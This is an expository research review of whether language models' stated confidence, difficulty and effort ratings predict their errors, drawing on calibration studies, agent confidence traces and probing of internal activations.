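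Treating each quartile as one score gives the ratings an AUROC of about 0.60 on clean problems and 0.55 on problems with the misleading passage. The exact ratings might do slightly better.

The example uses the rating of the clean version because Akimitsu formed the groups that way. A real team would have only the prompt with the misleading passage. If those prompts get slightly lower ratings on average, a fixed cut-off of 7.6 would probably send fewer of them for review and miss slightly more errors.

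### Misdirection or load

The passage counts as extraneous load, but it adds only about 16% to the length of a typical problem. It more likely does harm by suggesting a wrong step, as the cost of the machines does in the invented example.

Retrieval tests that hold length fixed show how much the content of added text can affect accuracy. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asked five small open models for the code. Neutral filler barely affected four of them, and one still answered almost perfectly with 32,000 tokens of it. When the filler was replaced with the same length of statements in the same format, some of which gave the river a different code, that model's accuracy dropped to 11–21%. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models scored 97–100% when no statement gave a different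 code for the river and 25–52% when at least one did.

The attention mechanism offers an explanation. A model divides its attention among the tokens it has read. If the true code's statement has score $s_E$ and the $n$ other tokens have scores $s_1$ to $s_n$, that statement receives the share

$$a = \frac{\exp(s_E)}{\exp(s_E) + \exp(s_1) + \dots + \exp(s_n)} .$$

Because the scores are exponents, a thousand unrelated tokens with low scores may add little to the denominator, while a few near-copies of the statement can halve its share of attention. Across the five models, $\log(1/a)$ explained 35–58% of the variation in how much probability the correct code lost, and the logarithm of text length explained 2–8%. Liu measured attention without altering it, so these figures don't prove that losing attention caused the errors.

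Results on more demanding tasks are less uniform. *MUDDLE* (2026) reports that documents on the same topic as the source hurt GPT-5 mini's performance more than random documents of the same length, but the effect was small and varied between models. In *Lost in the Noise*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70.2% on a set of varied reasoning puzzles, 66.3% with a random document added and 35.2% with a distractor that resembled the question. On competition maths, however, the random document lowered its score slightly more (from 87.7% to 81.3%) than the similar distractor did (to 83.2%).

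Akimitsu compared prompts containing the misleading passage with prompts that had no added text. Without a neutral passage of the same length, the experiment can't show how much of the 12.3-point loss came from misdirection. Misdirection is still a more plausible cause than added length, because the passage is short. If so, the ratings failed on prompts that contain a tempting wrong idea, and the result doesn't show how well they would work on very long prompts or prompts with scrambled lines.

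### How hard a problem looks

A difficulty rating given before solving can reflect only how hard the problem looks, unless the model starts solving it anyway. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard. Their shared judgement correlated moderately with actual performance across all the questions (0.59), but much less (0.23) after the researchers removed those on which nearly all models agreed or performed alike. The researchers suggest that the models judge difficulty by surface cues such as length, vocabulary and apparent complexity.

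*Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026) reports that the difficulty levels a model assigned to data science course questions also reflected text length rather than student performance. Length can't explain Akimitsu's ratings, though, because the versions with the passage are longer and the models rated them no harder. Familiar ideas in the passage may have made the problem look more routine, but the experiment did not test that.

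A model told not to solve a problem may try to solve it anyway. Moran and Whiting found that reasoning models often worked through maths problems when asked only whether they could solve them. If that happened in the economics experiment, some ratings reflect an attempt at the problem, possibly one that the passage had already misled. But a misled model may have no extra difficulty to report, even after it has finished. In the monopoly example, solving $100 - 2Q = 30$ takes no more work than solving $100 - 2Q = 20$.

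As with the tart problem, a level rating is defensible if it describes only the underlying task. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, define difficulty in a way that avoids relying on how a problem looks. For a group of models $M$ and a problem $p$,

$$\hat{D}_M(p) = \frac{\text{number of models in } M \text{ that answer } p \text{ incorrectly}}{\text{number of models in } M}.$$

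By this definition, the passage raises difficulty by about 0.12 on average, because that many more of the answers are wrong.

Reports made in advance are sometimes better than this. In *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked gpt-oss-120b to estimate its chance of solving competition maths problems before it answered them. On the 329 problems with a usable estimate, the AUROC was 0.859, compared with 0.60 for the economics ratings. It probably helped that the question asked about the model's own chance of success rather than about difficulty in general. The model may also have begun solving the problems before giving its estimates, and it may have seen the difficulty levels in the benchmark's metadata. None of these problems had a misleading passage added.

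Even this much better signal saved few tokens when Yang and colleagues used it to decide which problems needed a second, self-correcting procedure. With this selective approach, the model solved 78.0% of problems using an average of 45,000 tokens, compared with 78.5% using 47,600 when they applied the procedure to every problem.

Attempting a problem can give a model information that the wording doesn't. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) found that the AUROC of stated confidence on maths rose from 0.61 before answering to 0.77 afterwards for two proprietary models, but only from 0.59 to 0.62 for five open ones.

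### An experiment to separate the explanations

A follow-up could test both what causes the errors and what the ratings measure. Each model would attempt every problem in four versions: with no added text, with the misleading passage, with a neutral passage of the same length in the same place, and with several thousand tokens of neutral text. The last version would show whether ratings change when the prompt is much longer, even if a short passage doesn't affect them.

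Before and after each attempt, the researchers would ask the model how hard the problem is, as Akimitsu did, and how likely it is to answer this particular prompt correctly. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) has suitable wording for use before the attempt, with a request for a percentage and the instruction "Do not solve it at all". To enforce that instruction, the researchers could switch off the reasoning mode where possible and allow only a few tokens for the reply.

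| Possible result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy falls with the misleading passage but not with the short neutral one | Misdirection |
| Accuracy falls equally with both short passages | Any interruption to the problem does harm |
| Ratings stay level before the attempt and rise after it | Early ratings measure appearance, and the attempt adds information |
| Ratings stay level both before and after | The model doesn't detect the added risk, even after trying |
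| Difficulty ratings stay level, but stated chance of success falls | The model separates the problem from its presentation |

To interpret the ratings given after an attempt, the researchers would need to analyse those for wrong answers separately. If a model rated a problem as harder only when it had noticed the trap and avoided it, the average rating would rise, but the ratings would not help identify the remaining errors.

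The follow-up would also need more problems. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 0.181 points at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs a standard error of about $0.181 / 2.8 \approx 0.065$, compared with the 0.100 that Akimitsu obtained. If most of that uncertainty comes from differences between problems, the number required is roughly

$$60 \times \left(\frac{0.100}{0.065}\right)^2 \approx 142 .$$

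## How confidence and effort ratings respond as tasks get harder

The misleading passage in Akimitsu's experiment made problems harder to solve without making them look harder. Models' self-reports track difficulty better when the tasks themselves differ in difficulty. Stated confidence then usually falls as tasks get harder, but by less than accuracy does, so models are overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists described this *hard-easy effect* in people in the 1970s, and Michael and colleagues have measured it in language models.

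### A signal that moves too little

The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. Suppose a model's chance of success on a task is $p$, and that its average stated confidence on such tasks is

$$c = a + b\,p, \qquad 0 < b < 1 .$$

If $b$ were 1, confidence would rise and fall exactly as much as accuracy. If it were 0, confidence would not respond to difficulty at all. Overconfidence is then

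$$c - p = a - (1-b)\,p ,$$

which is positive when $p$ is below $a/(1-b)$ and negative when it is above. With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.5$, the model states 40% on tasks it gets right 20% of the time, and 75% on tasks it gets right 90% of the time. Nothing in this account requires vanity or any other motive, although some psychologists have proposed motives to explain overconfidence in people.

Even an ideal forecaster would show the hard-easy effect if it could judge difficulty only roughly. When it can't tell whether a question is hard, its best estimate lies closer to its usual success rate, which is too high for the hard questions and too low for the easy ones. The effect can therefore occur without bad calibration. It shows that the confidence ratings are missing information about difficulty, which the forecaster either lacked or left out.

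To measure the effect, a researcher also needs a way to rate difficulty that doesn't depend on the models' answers. If questions are sorted by how often models got them right, the "hard" group will include some on which the models were just unlucky, and the models' confidence on those questions will look too high.

### Guessing when a stranger will die

Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval. Each question provides a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses their age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Coming within 20 years is easy for a man who has already reached 80, but coming within one year is very hard when sex is the only clue.

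The true probability comes from life tables published by the US Social Security Administration. For a person of sex $s$ who has reached age $a$, a guess of $k$ with an allowed error of $r$ years succeeds with probability

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\, q_i(s),$$

where $S_i$ is the chance of living to age $i$ and $q_i$ is the chance of dying at that age. The difficulty of a question is 1 minus the highest $p$ that any guess could achieve.

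When the guess had to be within one year, the eleven models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but their accuracy was 9.6%. With 20 years allowed, confidence averaged 80.5% and accuracy was 92.0%. Confidence therefore rose by 46 percentage points while accuracy rose by 82, which gives a slope $b$ of about 0.56. A straight line through the two results implies overconfidence when accuracy is below about 66% and underconfidence when it is above.

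Individual models differ widely from these averages. Michael and colleagues regressed overconfidence on difficulty, and the last column below gives the slope for each model. Nearly every model guessed close to the best possible age, so accuracy falls by roughly one point for each point of difficulty. A slope near 1 therefore means confidence hardly changed, and a slope near 0 means it fell about as much as accuracy did.

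| Model | Average score | Average confidence | Hard-easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.09 |
| o3 | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 1.00 |

Claude Haiku 3 stated roughly the same confidence whether it had one year of leeway or twenty. The average slope was 0.17 for the five models that Michael and colleagues class as reasoning models and 0.73 for the other six. Stated confidence correlated with the actual probability at an average of 0.94 in the reasoning models and 0.48 in the others. The reasoning models also gave finer estimates, with about 61% of their confidence figures being multiples of 5%, compared with 91% for the rest.

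The two groups scored almost the same (54.2% and 52.8%), so better guesses can't explain this advantage. Reasoning isn't necessarily the cause either, because the models in the two groups also differ in size and age, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers count among the others, did better than Claude Sonnet 4. All eleven models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the effect is in current models.

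LifeEval is also an unusually favourable test of self-report. The wording of each question shows how hard it is, since one year is a narrower target than twenty. The uncertainty is about when a stranger will die, not about the model's own mistakes. With scores near the ceiling of 56.8%, the models made few mistakes they could have noticed. The correlation of 0.94 shows that reasoning models can work out a probability from what they know about lifespans and report it accurately. To warn a user about a wrong calculation, a model would instead have to notice the error or know how often it makes such errors.

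Michael and colleagues' other question sets do involve the models' own errors. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law-school entrance exam, which they got right 58.6% of the time, and underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did much better. Only the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, didn't follow this pattern. The pattern fits the hard-easy effect, but the question sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty.

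### Asking about effort and ability

The best evidence in favour of self-reports comes from asking models about more than their confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks, including coding, maths, translation and moral judgement. After each answer, the model rated seven things from 1 to 10. Three concerned competence: how much effort it had put in, how well it had understood the problem, and its ability to solve it. Three concerned feelings or goals, such as how pleasant the task was, and the last was its confidence that the answer was correct. The researchers treat all seven ratings as signals that might predict errors, and take no position on whether a model has any effort or pleasure to report.

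Effort and ability were usually the best predictors of failure. For each model, the researchers compared the AUROC of the best of the seven ratings with that of confidence.

| Average gain in AUROC over confidence | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary models | 0.101 | 0.067 |
| Open models | 0.084 | 0.089 |

These figures overstate what a developer would gain by asking about effort, because the researchers picked the best rating for each model after seeing the results. Confidence is one of the seven ratings, so the gain could not have been negative. A fairer comparison uses the same rating for every model. Bhattacharyya and colleagues sorted the tasks in five ways by the kind of knowledge or reasoning they require, which gives 17 overlapping categories. The table shows AUROC for some of these categories, averaged over the models.

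| Kind of task | Confidence | Effort | Best rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a procedure | 0.681 | 0.769 | Effort, 0.769 |
| Slow, deliberate reasoning | 0.638 | 0.722 | Effort, 0.722 |
| Quick, intuitive judgement | 0.697 | 0.665 | Ability, 0.718 |
| Recalling facts | 0.825 | 0.683 | Ability, 0.856 |
| Cause and effect | 0.587 | 0.540 | Understanding, 0.600 |
| Average of all 17 categories | 0.664 | 0.682 | 0.710 |

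Effort ratings outperform confidence ratings by less than 0.02 on average and by more than 0.08 on tasks that take several steps, but they do much worse than confidence ratings on factual recall. The recall result makes sense because a model can fail to recall a fact without doing more work than when it succeeds. Someone who knows what kind of task a system handles can choose the rating that works better for it.

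Part of effort's advantage may come from how models use the scale. They rated their confidence 10 out of 10 in 37.3% of cases, and those ratings can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Only 6.0% of effort ratings were 1 out of 10, the corresponding end of the scale.

The researchers also report that effort is better calibrated than confidence. To test this, they reversed the effort ratings and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, as if they were probabilities of success. On the hard tasks, Llama 3.3 70B's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 49 points, while its reversed effort rating exceeded it by only 6. The comparison is a little artificial because the model wasn't asked for a probability when it rated its effort, and a rating that stays near the middle of the scale will look moderate whatever it measures. The AUROC results are more convincing because they don't depend on that conversion.

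### What an outside reader could have told from the question

A model could produce a useful effort rating without monitoring its own work at all, by noticing that the question is long or looks hard. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested both possibilities. They fitted one regression that predicts correct answers from the outside information alone and another that adds the model's rating. The improvement is

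$$\Delta R^2 = \frac{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_0},$$

where $L_{\text{base}}$ and $L_{\text{full}}$ are the log-likelihoods of the two regressions and $L_0$ is that of a regression that uses only the overall success rate. A value of 0 means that the rating adds nothing.

Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the 12 models, provided an outside measure of difficulty by rating how easily a language model would solve each question and, separately, how easily a college graduate would.

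| Information already in the regression | Effort | Ability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks: length of prompt and reply | 0.088 | 0.061 | 0.058 |
| Standard tasks: outside difficulty ratings | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Hard tasks: length of prompt and reply | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.067 |
| Hard tasks: outside difficulty ratings | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.010 |

Reply length explains little of the effort ratings' ability to predict correctness. After the researchers controlled for length, effort still predicted correctness in all 12 models, and it added more predictive value than confidence did. Effort ratings also correlated only weakly with reply length, at 0.14 on standard tasks and 0.10 on hard ones.

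Controlling for difficulty removed most of the predictive value of all three ratings, and effort lost its lead. On standard tasks, effort's added predictive value fell from 0.088 to 0.008, slightly less than confidence's. When the researchers controlled for each of the two outside ratings separately, confidence added more than effort in five of the six comparisons. On hard tasks, with both outside ratings included, effort remained a significant predictor in only half the models.

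Another model that reads only the question can therefore provide most of the information in an effort rating. The models also agreed closely about which tasks took effort. On a scale where 1 means that all 12 ranked the tasks identically, their agreement was 0.83 for effort and 0.57 for confidence. This is consistent with effort ratings mostly reflecting a shared idea of which tasks are hard. The small part of the information that Claude's ratings don't capture may come from the attempt itself, or from errors in those ratings, which are only one model's opinion. Claude may also have partly solved some questions before rating them, which would make the control stricter than it looks.

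A system that has no outside difficulty rating can still use effort ratings to find hard questions. But a rating that mostly reflects how hard a question looks will probably miss errors with other causes, as the ratings did in the economics experiment.

### Rating a task before attempting it

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also asked six of the models to rate their confidence, expected effort, ability or all three before attempting the hard tasks. Each model could then decline to answer. To see how informative the ratings were, the researchers ranked the questions from most to least promising by rating, measured accuracy on the top-ranked questions at every possible cutoff, and averaged the results. Random ranking would give roughly the model's overall accuracy, shown in the second column.

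| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Sorted by confidence | Sorted by effort | Sorted by all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 0.385 | 0.591 | 0.575 | 0.616 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.282 | 0.517 | 0.490 | 0.509 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.382 | 0.574 | 0.569 | 0.620 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.524 | 0.663 | 0.719 | 0.707 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.277 | 0.584 | 0.534 | 0.610 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.266 | 0.385 | 0.436 | 0.503 |

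All the ratings did far better than random sorting. But effort did worse than confidence in four of the six models, so its advantage in ratings made after the task does not reliably carry over to ratings made beforehand. Averaging all three ratings worked best for four models, perhaps partly because an average produces fewer ties than a single rating.

The models did not always act on their ratings. Gemini's effort ratings were informative, but it almost never declined a question. Claude declined many. Its accuracy was 28.2% when it had to answer every question. When it could decline, its accuracy on the questions it answered was 39.4% if it considered effort first and 35.2% if it considered confidence first.

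The results by task show two reasons for Claude's improvement. On factual recall questions, it declined 61%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 21.7% to 50.3%. On very hard maths questions, it declined 67% but got only 3.1% of the rest right, compared with 4.1% when it answered them all. Claude could apparently tell that the maths questions as a group were too hard for it, but not which ones it would solve. Declining them still raised its overall score, because the total then included fewer questions that it nearly always got wrong.

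### Ranking questions by difficulty

Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, asked 15 models to rank questions by difficulty instead of giving each one a score. Each model sorted groups of four questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, from easiest to hardest for itself, then answered them in separate sessions. Questions the model got right counted as easier than those it got wrong, and questions with the same outcome were ordered by how many tokens the model used, with fewer meaning easier.

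The larger models ordered about 70% of the pairs correctly and the smaller ones about 60%; guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1 did best, at 73%. Reasoning models answered more questions correctly than comparable models without reasoning (88.2% against 80.1%) but were no better at ranking them (68.3% against 68.7%).

The ranking scores mainly measure whether a model can predict which of two answers will be longer, rather than whether it can predict failure. If a model answers 88.2% of questions correctly and its errors are spread at random, both answers in a pair will be right about 78% of the time and both wrong about 1% of the time. In those pairs, only the number of tokens determines which question counts as harder. The same is true of about 68% of pairs for a model with 80.1% accuracy. The questions came from ten subjects, so a model could get many pairs right just by knowing that abstract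 algebra takes more working than geography.

Ezra and colleagues also asked each model to write a multiple-choice question that it would probably get wrong. A small Llama model wrote "What is the capital of France?" and explained that it might choose Berlin. Larger models chose more obscure facts, but they too could usually answer their own questions. The request nearly contradicted itself, because the model also had to supply the correct answer. Still, the Llama model's explanation shows how a self-report can sound like an admission of weakness without reflecting what the model can do.

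### Confidence partway through a long task

An agent that works through dozens of steps has many chances to report trouble before it fails. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters on research questions that required web searches. The agents could take up to 80 actions and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step.

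| | Halfway | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 77.05% | 64.99% |
| Share of runs that succeed | 30.77% | 30.77% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.463 | 0.342 |
| AUROC | about 0.60 | 0.85 |

At both points, the calibration error equals the gap between average confidence and the success rate. This can happen only if the agents were overconfident, or at best perfectly calibrated, at every level of confidence, including when they stated 50%.

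The halfway reports were also nearly useless for telling which runs would fail. If a system flagged every run with confidence below 80%, then 68% of the flagged runs would fail, compared with 62% of all runs. Applied to the reports at the end, the same rule would catch 46% of the failures, and 95% of its flags would be correct. Raising the threshold to 90% would catch 76% of the failures, with 88% of the flags correct. The improvement came late, with the AUROC of confidence still below 0.70 nine-tenths of the way through. Measures based on token probabilities did no better at any point, and combining them with confidence didn't help.

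Li and colleagues trace the problem to *path switching*, where an agent drops one line of search and starts another. In one run, the agent had to find a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, reporting 70% confidence and then 65%. It then switched to searching for Nobel laureates, and found the right man, Francis L. Bartels, only after combining the two clues. Its early ratings applied to searches it later abandoned. On one of the three benchmarks, 87% of runs contained at least one switch, and the average was 8.5 per run.

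The timing supports this explanation. The correlation between confidence and success stayed below 0.15 until the last switch in a run, then rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 over the next five steps. Agents switched less often in coding tasks, where a command can change files and make it hard to start again, and their confidence at the halfway point predicted success with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78. Coding also differs from web research in other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that switching is the cause.

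By the end, confidence had risen by 15 points in successful runs and fallen by 6 in failed ones, compared with its average over the first 70% of the run. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 12-point fall in the table, because if three runs in ten succeed, the rise and fall almost cancel out. Either confidence peaks around the halfway point or the two results average over different sets of runs. This discrepancy makes the size of the changes uncertain, but it doesn't affect the finding that confidence separates successful from failed runs much better at the end.

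It is better to wait until a run ends before acting on low confidence. When the researchers compared two existing methods, restarting runs that finished with low confidence gave higher accuracy for the same number of steps than interrupting runs whenever their confidence dipped. This held for both models and all three benchmarks.

### Work without an answer key

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks whose answers a researcher can check. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, instead tests models on its own staff's work, which includes graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two that score highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its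 employees.

Even top-scoring models therefore fall short on such work, so a reliable warning from the model would be useful. It would be harder to test than the ratings in the other studies, because calibration and AUROC treat each answer as right or wrong, and a research plan can be partly good.

### From harder tasks to heavier load

These studies compare different questions or different points in a run, which limits how far their results apply to cluttered or misleading prompts. Few studies hold a task fixed and add load, as Akimitsu did.

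Under the hard-easy effect, confidence should fall under load, but by less than accuracy. At the LifeEval average, a 12-point loss of accuracy would lower stated confidence by about 7 points. The load experiments found a smaller response. Difficulty ratings stayed level when a misleading passage caused errors, and irrelevant text raised Qwen3-32B's confidence in the same reasoning. The sizes aren't directly comparable, because neither experiment used LifeEval's scale or models. But for any positive $b$, confidence should fall when accuracy does, so something besides a weak signal must explain at least the second result.

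AUROC values don't carry over either, because a set of varied tasks makes any rating look better. Suppose half of a model's tasks are easy ones that it gets right 90% of the time, and half are hard ones that it gets right 30% of the time. It gives every easy task the same good rating and every hard task the same bad one. Easy tasks then make up 75% of its correct answers and 12.5% of its wrong ones, so

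$$\text{AUROC} = 0.75 \times 0.875 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.75 \times 0.125 + 0.25 \times 0.875) \approx 0.81 .$$

Within either kind of task, the same ratings have an AUROC of 0.5. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found signs of this in their data. The more a model's accuracy varied between the tasks in a subject area, the better its ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.54 for confidence and the other competence ratings. If a company's model reads only contracts, some tidy and some cluttered, its ratings will probably separate right answers from wrong ones less well than the published figures suggest.

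In a cluttered environment, asking an agent for ratings at the end of a long run is probably still better than asking halfway, since the agent has at least as many reasons to change its approach.

It is unclear whether effort ratings would rise under load. Longer prompts got somewhat higher effort ratings on the standard tasks (a correlation of 0.29), so thousands of words of padding might raise the ratings. But shuffling the lines of the tart problems, which doesn't change their length, caused far more errors than adding text did. A model might rate a shuffled prompt as more effort because it looks messy, but a short misleading passage lacks that cue.

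## Why a model's report can differ from its internal state

A model's rating can warn of an error only if three conditions hold. Something in the model's activations must vary with its chance of success. The computation that produces the rating must use that signal. And training must leave the model able to report the signal, rather than in the habit of writing "95%" regardless of it.

Load could interfere with a model's ability to detect a mistake or to report it. Suppose a model gets the shuffled tart problem wrong and states 95% confidence. It may have used a line from another problem without anything in its activations marking the mistake, so rewording the question would not produce a warning. Or its activations may mark the mistake, but its confidence rating may depend on something else. The model may also give 95% to almost everything. The reply looks the same in each case, so telling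 them apart requires looking inside the network.

### Signals of difficulty and correctness

The usual tool is a linear probe, which takes the activations $h$ at one point in the network and computes a weighted sum:

$$\hat{y} = w^\top h + b .$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $\hat{y}$ matches a known label, such as a difficulty level. If $\hat{y}$ also matches the labels on new problems, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it.

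In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained probes on activations from 60 models, taken at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. The table shows how closely the best probe's ranking of the problems matched their recorded difficulty.

| Problems | Source of the difficulty labels | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| AMC (competition maths) | Human results | 0.88 |
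| Codeforces (programming contests) | Human results | 0.81 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | Language models' results | 0.58 |

Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent what people find hard better than what models find hard. But their comparison changes both the problems and the source of the difficulty labels. GSM8K contains only elementary-school arithmetic, so its problems probably vary less in difficulty. A fairer test would use the same problems with both kinds of label.

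The distinction matters for load because how often people solve a problem depends on the problem itself and doesn't change when someone shuffles the lines of the prompt. A probe for human difficulty could correctly classify the tart problem as easy in both versions and give no warning of the error.

Lugoloobi and Russell trained a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model further with reinforcement learning. As the model's accuracy rose, the probe for human difficulty improved, while the probe for model-derived difficulty got worse. One possible reason is that the GSM8K labels reflect the results of earlier models and went out of date as this one improved.

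Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, tried to find the parts of the network that carry the signal. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they identified four attention heads that respond more to easy maths problems and four that respond more to hard ones. Turning the "hard" heads up and the "easy" heads down raised the probe's reading for problems of difficulty 3 from 2.7 to 3.8. That test is partly circular, because the researchers had used the same probe to choose the heads. In a check with a separately trained probe, adjusting the chosen heads to make problems look easier lowered Qwen's reading by 0.135, less than the 0.370 drop from adjusting random heads. The chosen heads did better than random ones in two other models. There is good evidence for a difficulty signal, but weak evidence that these heads produce it.

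Other probes predict whether the model itself will be right. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, had a model answer each question 50 times and trained a probe to predict its success rate from activations at the end of the prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe explained up to 55% of the variation in success rate on new questions. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* compares probes with stated confidence on the same answers from Gemma 3 4B. The model stated near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time. Its stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.837 for the best probe.

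The signal isn't always that strong. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) probed the larger Gemma 3 27B just before it answered multiple-choice questions about obscure facts, and got an AUROC of at most 0.59. Timing may explain part of the difference, since activations read after an answer can reflect that answer.

A probe that predicts correctness may be tracking something that only correlates with correctness. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe on models' first answers, froze it, and then continued the conversations. Qwen2.5-7B stuck to a wrong answer when asked to answer again on 80 questions, and the probe's reading rose on 79 of them. Tran concludes that in this model the probe tracks how firmly an answer persists. Results from Llama 3 8B gave some support to this, but the pattern did not hold on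 new questions in four other models.

### Separate directions for being right and sounding sure

Miao and Ungar trained a second probe to predict the confidence that the model would state. This was easier than predicting its accuracy, and the probe explained up to 85% of the variation. The weights of each probe define a direction in the space of activations, and the cosine of the angle between two directions measures how far they agree:

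$$\cos(w_1, w_2) = \frac{w_1 \cdot w_2}{\lVert w_1 \rVert \, \lVert w_2 \rVert} .$$

In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the directions for accuracy and stated confidence stayed below 0.04 in every layer. A cosine of 1 means that two directions are the same, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they are opposite. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative, so the accuracy and confidence directions are almost as unrelated as random ones.

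Since a single pair of directions could miss some overlap, Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the sets was 76 to 80 degrees, compared with 79 for random sets. But the two quantities can be correlated even if their directions are orthogonal, because activations can vary along both directions together from one question to the next. Stated confidence usually predicts correctness a little better than chance, so it reflects some of the model's internal information about correctness.

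The relationship between confidence and accuracy changed when the prompt also asked the model to solve the problem. For this comparison, Miao and Ungar used a simpler definition of the confidence direction, the difference between the average activations for high and low stated confidence, and defined the accuracy direction the same way. When Qwen2.5-7B only had to rate its chance of solving a problem, the cosine between the two directions rose to 0.26. When it had to rate its confidence and then solve the problem, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, meaning that the direction for higher confidence pointed away from the direction for higher accuracy.

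They call this *reasoning contamination* and suggest that the network treats signs of effort as signs of engagement, which inflates confidence on hard problems. But their main analysis uses activations from the end of the prompt, before the model has begun to reason, so the request to do two things may be enough to cause the change. If so, this is the closest evidence that a second task disturbs the link between correctness and stated confidence. However, it comes from small models, and we can't tell from an opposed pair of directions how much worse the ratings become.

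Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to correct the ratings. For each question, the probe estimated the model's chance of success. The researchers looked up how strong a push to the activations along the confidence direction would produce a rating equal to that estimate, applied the push while the model gave its rating, and averaged 50 ratings. On competition maths, this lowered ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen2.5-7B. The reductions ranged from 3.4-fold to 10.6-fold, a wider range than the "4–7×" in the paper's summary.

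The result shows that the network contained useful information that the original ratings left out. The method is roundabout in practice, because the corrected number comes from the probe, and a developer who can read the activations could use the probe's estimate directly.

*Wired for Overconfidence* searches for the components that raise a model's stated confidence. Two 3-billion-parameter models answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. When a model was confidently wrong, the researchers replaced its answer in the conversation with the correct one and kept everything else the same. In some cases the model's confidence then fell sharply, although the answer was now right. Using those cases, the researchers traced the inflated scores to fewer than 0.6% of the models' connections. Removing these connections eliminated 74–79% of the models' preference for high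 numbers over low ones.

Adjusting the ten most important components lowered ECE on one set of questions from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 in Llama. Much of this gain could come from the models reporting lower confidence on all answers, which can bring ECE to zero without separating any right answers from wrong ones, as in the twenty-task example.

### When a model forms its confidence

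A model might work out its confidence only when it reaches the request for a rating, by looking back at the question and its answer. Or it might evaluate the answer as it finishes writing it and retrieve the result later. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested both possibilities, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then the instructions for the rating. This kind of transformer can attend only to earlier tokens, so what it computes at the line break cannot depend on the request for a rating.

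In one experiment, researchers took the model's activations at the line break from a question on which it was confident and inserted them while it processed a question on which it was not. The model's confidence rating went up, although the second question and its answer stayed the same. The reverse swap lowered the rating. Swaps between questions with similar confidence did not produce these shifts.

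In another experiment, researchers blocked parts of the model's attention as it produced the rating. Blocking attention to the question and answer changed the rating's first token about 10% of the time, no more than blocking an irrelevant position did. Blocking attention to the line break changed it up to 21% of the time. The model therefore seems mostly to retrieve an evaluation it has already made. The effects are partial, so other routes probably contribute.

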